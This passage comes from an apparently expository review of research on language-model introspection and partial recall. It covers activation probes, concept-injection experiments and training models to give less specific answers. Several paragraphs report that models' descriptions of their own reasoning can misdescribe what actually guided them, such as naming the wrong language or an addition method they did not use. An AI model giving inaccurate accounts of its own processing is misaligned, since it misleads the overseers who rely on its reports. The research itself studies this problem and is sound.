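| Probe trained on the model's activations | no answer | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if it could pick out the word | no answer | 0.52–0.70 |
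| Confidence that the model writes as a number from 0 to 100 | a written rating | 0.50–0.59 |

The first two signals have an advantage because they use answers that the model has already given. The last three are available before the model tries to name the word, and of these, the written number was the least informative. The models wrote only 3 to 19 different values, even after the researchers told them to use the full range.

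The probability of "Yes" is part of the model's output, so some information about the coming failure reaches the end of the model's processing. However, the number the model writes hardly reflects that information. None of the signals reliably showed which of the missing words the model would recognize.

Xia and colleagues also found that most of what the probes detected could be explained much more simply by some words being harder than others. A prediction based only on features such as the word's frequency and length reached an AUC of 0.60 to 0.61 in English and 0.73 to 0.75 in Chinese, where it beat every probe. The average failure rate of the other five models on the same word predicted a model's failures better than a probe of its own activations did, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93. The probe may still be useful for catching errors, since it needs no other models, but it is not evidence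 that a model has special knowledge of its own memory.

Models' descriptions of their own behavior may be similarly unspecific. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models described themselves very consistently, but each model's description fitted other models about as well as it fitted the model that gave it.

Comparing two attempts at the same question can rule out difficulty as an explanation. Kirin (2026) did this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* with Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin trained a probe on the model's activations during its first 48 tokens of reasoning about logic puzzles, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written.

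In a second set of 1,164 puzzles, those probabilities together with simple facts about each puzzle did about as well as the probe, so difficulty could again explain much of the result. But when one attempt at a puzzle was right and another wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. Difficulty can't explain that, because both attempts were at the same puzzle.

However, a separate language model that Kirin trained to judge the visible text did about as well as the probe, so much of the information was already in what Ouro-RLTT had written. The puzzles also state all the facts needed to solve them, so the result concerns reasoning more than recall. Kirin found no evidence that Ouro-RLTT uses the signal.

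### Knowing the name in the question

Another internal signal does help cause a model to say "I don't know". In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found directions in models' activations that indicate whether the model knows of the person, film or other entity in a question. Adding these directions to the activations could make a model refuse to answer questions about people it knew of, or invent facts about people it did not.

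A language model can recognize the name in a question without being able to recall the answer. A familiar question can likewise make people confident that they know an answer when they do not. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a similar error in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which by default declines to answer unless it recognizes the name. When the researchers asked it for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it recognized his name and gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write.

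A model can also make the opposite error. If it does not recognize the chemist's name, it may report no knowledge of her, even if something in the question has led it to represent "French".

### What reaches a model's statements

A model that represents "French" when it fails to name the city may still be unable to report it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes experiments on which representations affect what Claude says. In one, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", that word ranked high in the J-lens. When they replaced the J-lens direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

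They then tested whether other representations of a concept had the same effect. For each concept, they recorded the model's activations just before it responded to a request such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, which combined up to 16 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance.

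The researchers scaled both parts to the same size and used each to replace the item the model had chosen. Swapping the J-space part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

This advantage is partly built into the method, since the J-lens picks out directions by their effect on what a model says. It is more informative that the remainder had so little effect despite containing most of the variance. A probe might easily find "French" in the remainder even though the model could not report it.

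A model can also keep something in the J-space until it is needed to answer a question. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that they might have inserted a thought into its activations, then added the J-lens direction for "lightning" while it was reading the message. The model later reported detecting lightning, but did not say the word earlier in its response. When the researchers disabled the 1% of attention heads that were best at carrying J-space content between tokens, the model's rate of reporting such thoughts fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling random heads did not lower the rate.

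This experiment follows a method from Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), which gives four conditions for a genuine report of an internal state. The report must be accurate and causally depend on the state. The model must not have inferred the state from text it has already written. The model must also represent that it is in the state, not just put the state's content into words.

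The last two conditions are easy to overlook. A model that has written "perhaps Lyon or Marseille" can infer from that text that it is considering French cities. A model might also complete "I know it was a" with "French" because it has a strong tendency to produce that word, without representing anything about its own memory.

To test for the last condition, the researchers asked models whether they noticed an inserted thought, not just what they were thinking about. A tendency to say "shouting", for example, would not by itself lead a model to answer yes. At the best layer and insertion strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an insertion, the production models never claimed to notice one. But this evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not find the model's internal representation of its own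 state.

So a report can depend on an internal state, but even these models did not report that state in most trials. A model may therefore represent a category without reporting it. Partial knowledge that remains after a failed recall could also be harder to report than a concept that researchers have added at the most effective strength. But Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best overall, so newer models may be more reliable.

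### Recall that does not use the J-space

The J-space may contain nothing about the category even when the category affects the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found that models can use information automatically without putting it in the J-space. In one experiment, Claude continued a text with lines of roughly equal length. It broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers instead asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and Claude answered 46. They then swapped the directions for the forties with those for the sixties, and it answered 65. The same kind of swap did not change where it broke the lines.

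A question can thus bring information into the J-space. Asking "Do you know which country the city is in?" might let the model report a category that it had previously used only automatically. But the question may also change the model's state from what it was when recall failed.

Gurnee and colleagues list one-step factual recall among the tasks that models can do without the J-space, but their own results are mixed. They removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for the words the model was most likely to say next. Scores hardly changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that includes many factual questions. But on TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce an answer to a trivia question, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

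The difference resembles the one between recognition and recall, but the two tests also use different questions, and some trivia questions take more than one step. The safest conclusion is that only some factual answers depend on the J-space.

When a model fails to recall "Lyon", it could in principle still report "French" if it represents that category in the J-space. If "French" affects only automatic processing, the model might answer "Marseille" instead of "Lyon" but answer "I don't know" when asked for the country. The J-space could also contain "Lyon", "Marseille" and "Paris" but no word for what they have in common, in which case the model would have to infer the category before it could report it.

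A report can also match the J-space and still misdescribe what guides the model's behavior. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the experiment with Spanish passages, Claude said the passage was in French. But when asked to continue the passage under the same swap, it wrote fluent Spanish. Dehaene and colleagues compare this to the way people sometimes invent explanations for their own actions. They also mention earlier work in which a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it used. A model that says "I narrowed it down to France" may therefore be right about France without having narrowed anything down.

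### Giving a coarser answer

A model can convey partial knowledge without describing its own state. If it is sure only of the year someone was born, it can answer "1879" instead of making up a day. This means choosing how precise an answer to give (its grain size), as people do.

Most tests of factual knowledge give no credit for answers that are correct but less specific than the expected one. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced GRANOLA-EQ, a question set that lists correct answers at several levels of detail. For the question of who wrote *The Golden Gate*, it accepts "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" and "a novelist". The paper also introduced DRAG, a method in which a model answers several times and then gives the most specific answer that is consistent with its attempts. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv,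 2026) extended the idea to longer texts by replacing doubtful claims with coarser ones.

In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) trained four models to choose how specific to be in a single answer. They first asked each model 20 times for the dates and places of birth and death of well-known people. If at least 16 answers agreed at some level of detail, they trained the model to answer at the most specific such level. For example, if a model named various days but nearly always the year 1879, they trained it to answer "1879". If the answers had too little in common, they trained it to say that it did not know. They also used some GRANOLA-EQ questions, for which they chose the most specific level at which the model preferred the right answer to 20 wrong ones.

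They scored a correct date by how much it narrowed down a period of 1,000 years. If the answer covers $w$ years, the score is

$$G = \frac{\log(1000/w)}{\log(1000 \times 365)}.$$

A correct day scores 1 point, a correct year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A wrong answer loses 1 point at any level, and "I don't know" scores 0. With these scores, a model should choose the full date over the year only if it is at least 77% sure of the day, assuming the year is right.

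The table shows average scores for dates. "Told to adapt" means the researchers asked the untrained model to be less specific when unsure. For "one fixed level", they shortened all its more specific answers to the same level, which they chose afterwards to give the best score. That level was the century for the smallest model and the year for the others.

| Model | Untrained | Told to adapt | DRAG | One fixed level | Trained |
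|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.74 | −0.74 | −0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Asking the models for coarser answers helped little. Training helped all four models, and for Ministral and Qwen it clearly beat shortening every answer to the year. These two models had therefore learned something about when to be less specific, or when not to answer. For Gemma, always giving the year would have worked better than training.

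The fixed level also provides evidence about partial recall. When the researchers shortened Ministral's dates to the year, the share of correct answers rose from 38% to 75%. Many of its wrong dates must have contained the right year, which the question does not reveal. Part of the increase occurred because the reference data contained only a year for some people, so the researchers had counted any full date for them as wrong.

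The results for places are harder to interpret because Ellinger and Groh supplied the category themselves. If a model named several French cities, they looked up the country in a database and trained the model to answer "France". They assumed that a model which names a city has also learned its country, which is usually reasonable. Consistent answers can also be wrong, so a model that consistently gives the wrong year would learn to state that year.

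Ellinger and Groh also found, on three other sets of questions, that training made the models' answers coarser more often when the untrained model had been unsure. The odds of a coarser answer were 11.3 times as high at low confidence as at high confidence for Qwen on GRANOLA-EQ, but only 1.3 times as high for LFM on another set, SimpleQA.

Some coarse answers add nothing to the question. If someone asks who wrote a book, "an author" is correct but useless. The researchers compared the models with a system that always gave such answers, ranking correct answers first, no answer second, and wrong answers last. The system won more often than it lost against every model, trained or not.

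A better measure is how often a model gives a correct answer that is more specific than the useless one. Training raised this rate for all four models. Gemma's rose from 25% to 32%, but after training it also made more errors, giving many wrong answers where it had previously declined to answer.

### When a report is informative

A report of partial knowledge can be accurate without being informative. Let $C$ mean that a model has the right country for a birthplace it cannot name, and let $R$ mean that it says it knows the country. Then

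$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\text{not } C \mid R)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

The more often a model claims partial knowledge when it has it, relative to when it doesn't, the more informative the claim is. Suppose a model fails to name 100 birthplaces but has the right country for 60 of them. If it claims to know the country in 45 of those 60 cases (75%) and in 10 of the other 40 (25%), the ratio of the two rates is 3, and 82% of its claims are true. If it instead makes the claim in 30 of the other 40 cases, the ratio is 1, and 60% of its claims are true, which is no better than the 60% of all cases in which it has the right country.

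To calculate this fraction, researchers need a measure of $C$ that doesn't rely on the report, such as whether the model's repeated guesses at the city are mostly in the right country. They also have to account for any clues to the country in the question and the person's name.

A model might give an informative report by making a good guess about which facts are obscure, as Xia and colleagues' results suggest, rather than by accessing its own memory. To be evidence of such access, the reports should therefore predict the model's partial knowledge better than the question's difficulty or another model's reports do. The model should also report before writing any guesses at the answer, so that it can't base the report on them.

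The most direct test would be to find questions for which a model fails to name a French city but says that the city is French, and then replace the model's representation of "French" with its representation of "Japanese". If the representation causes the report, the model should now say that the city is Japanese, and a random change of the same size should not have this effect. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with the language of a passage, but the model could read the passage and did not have to recall anything.
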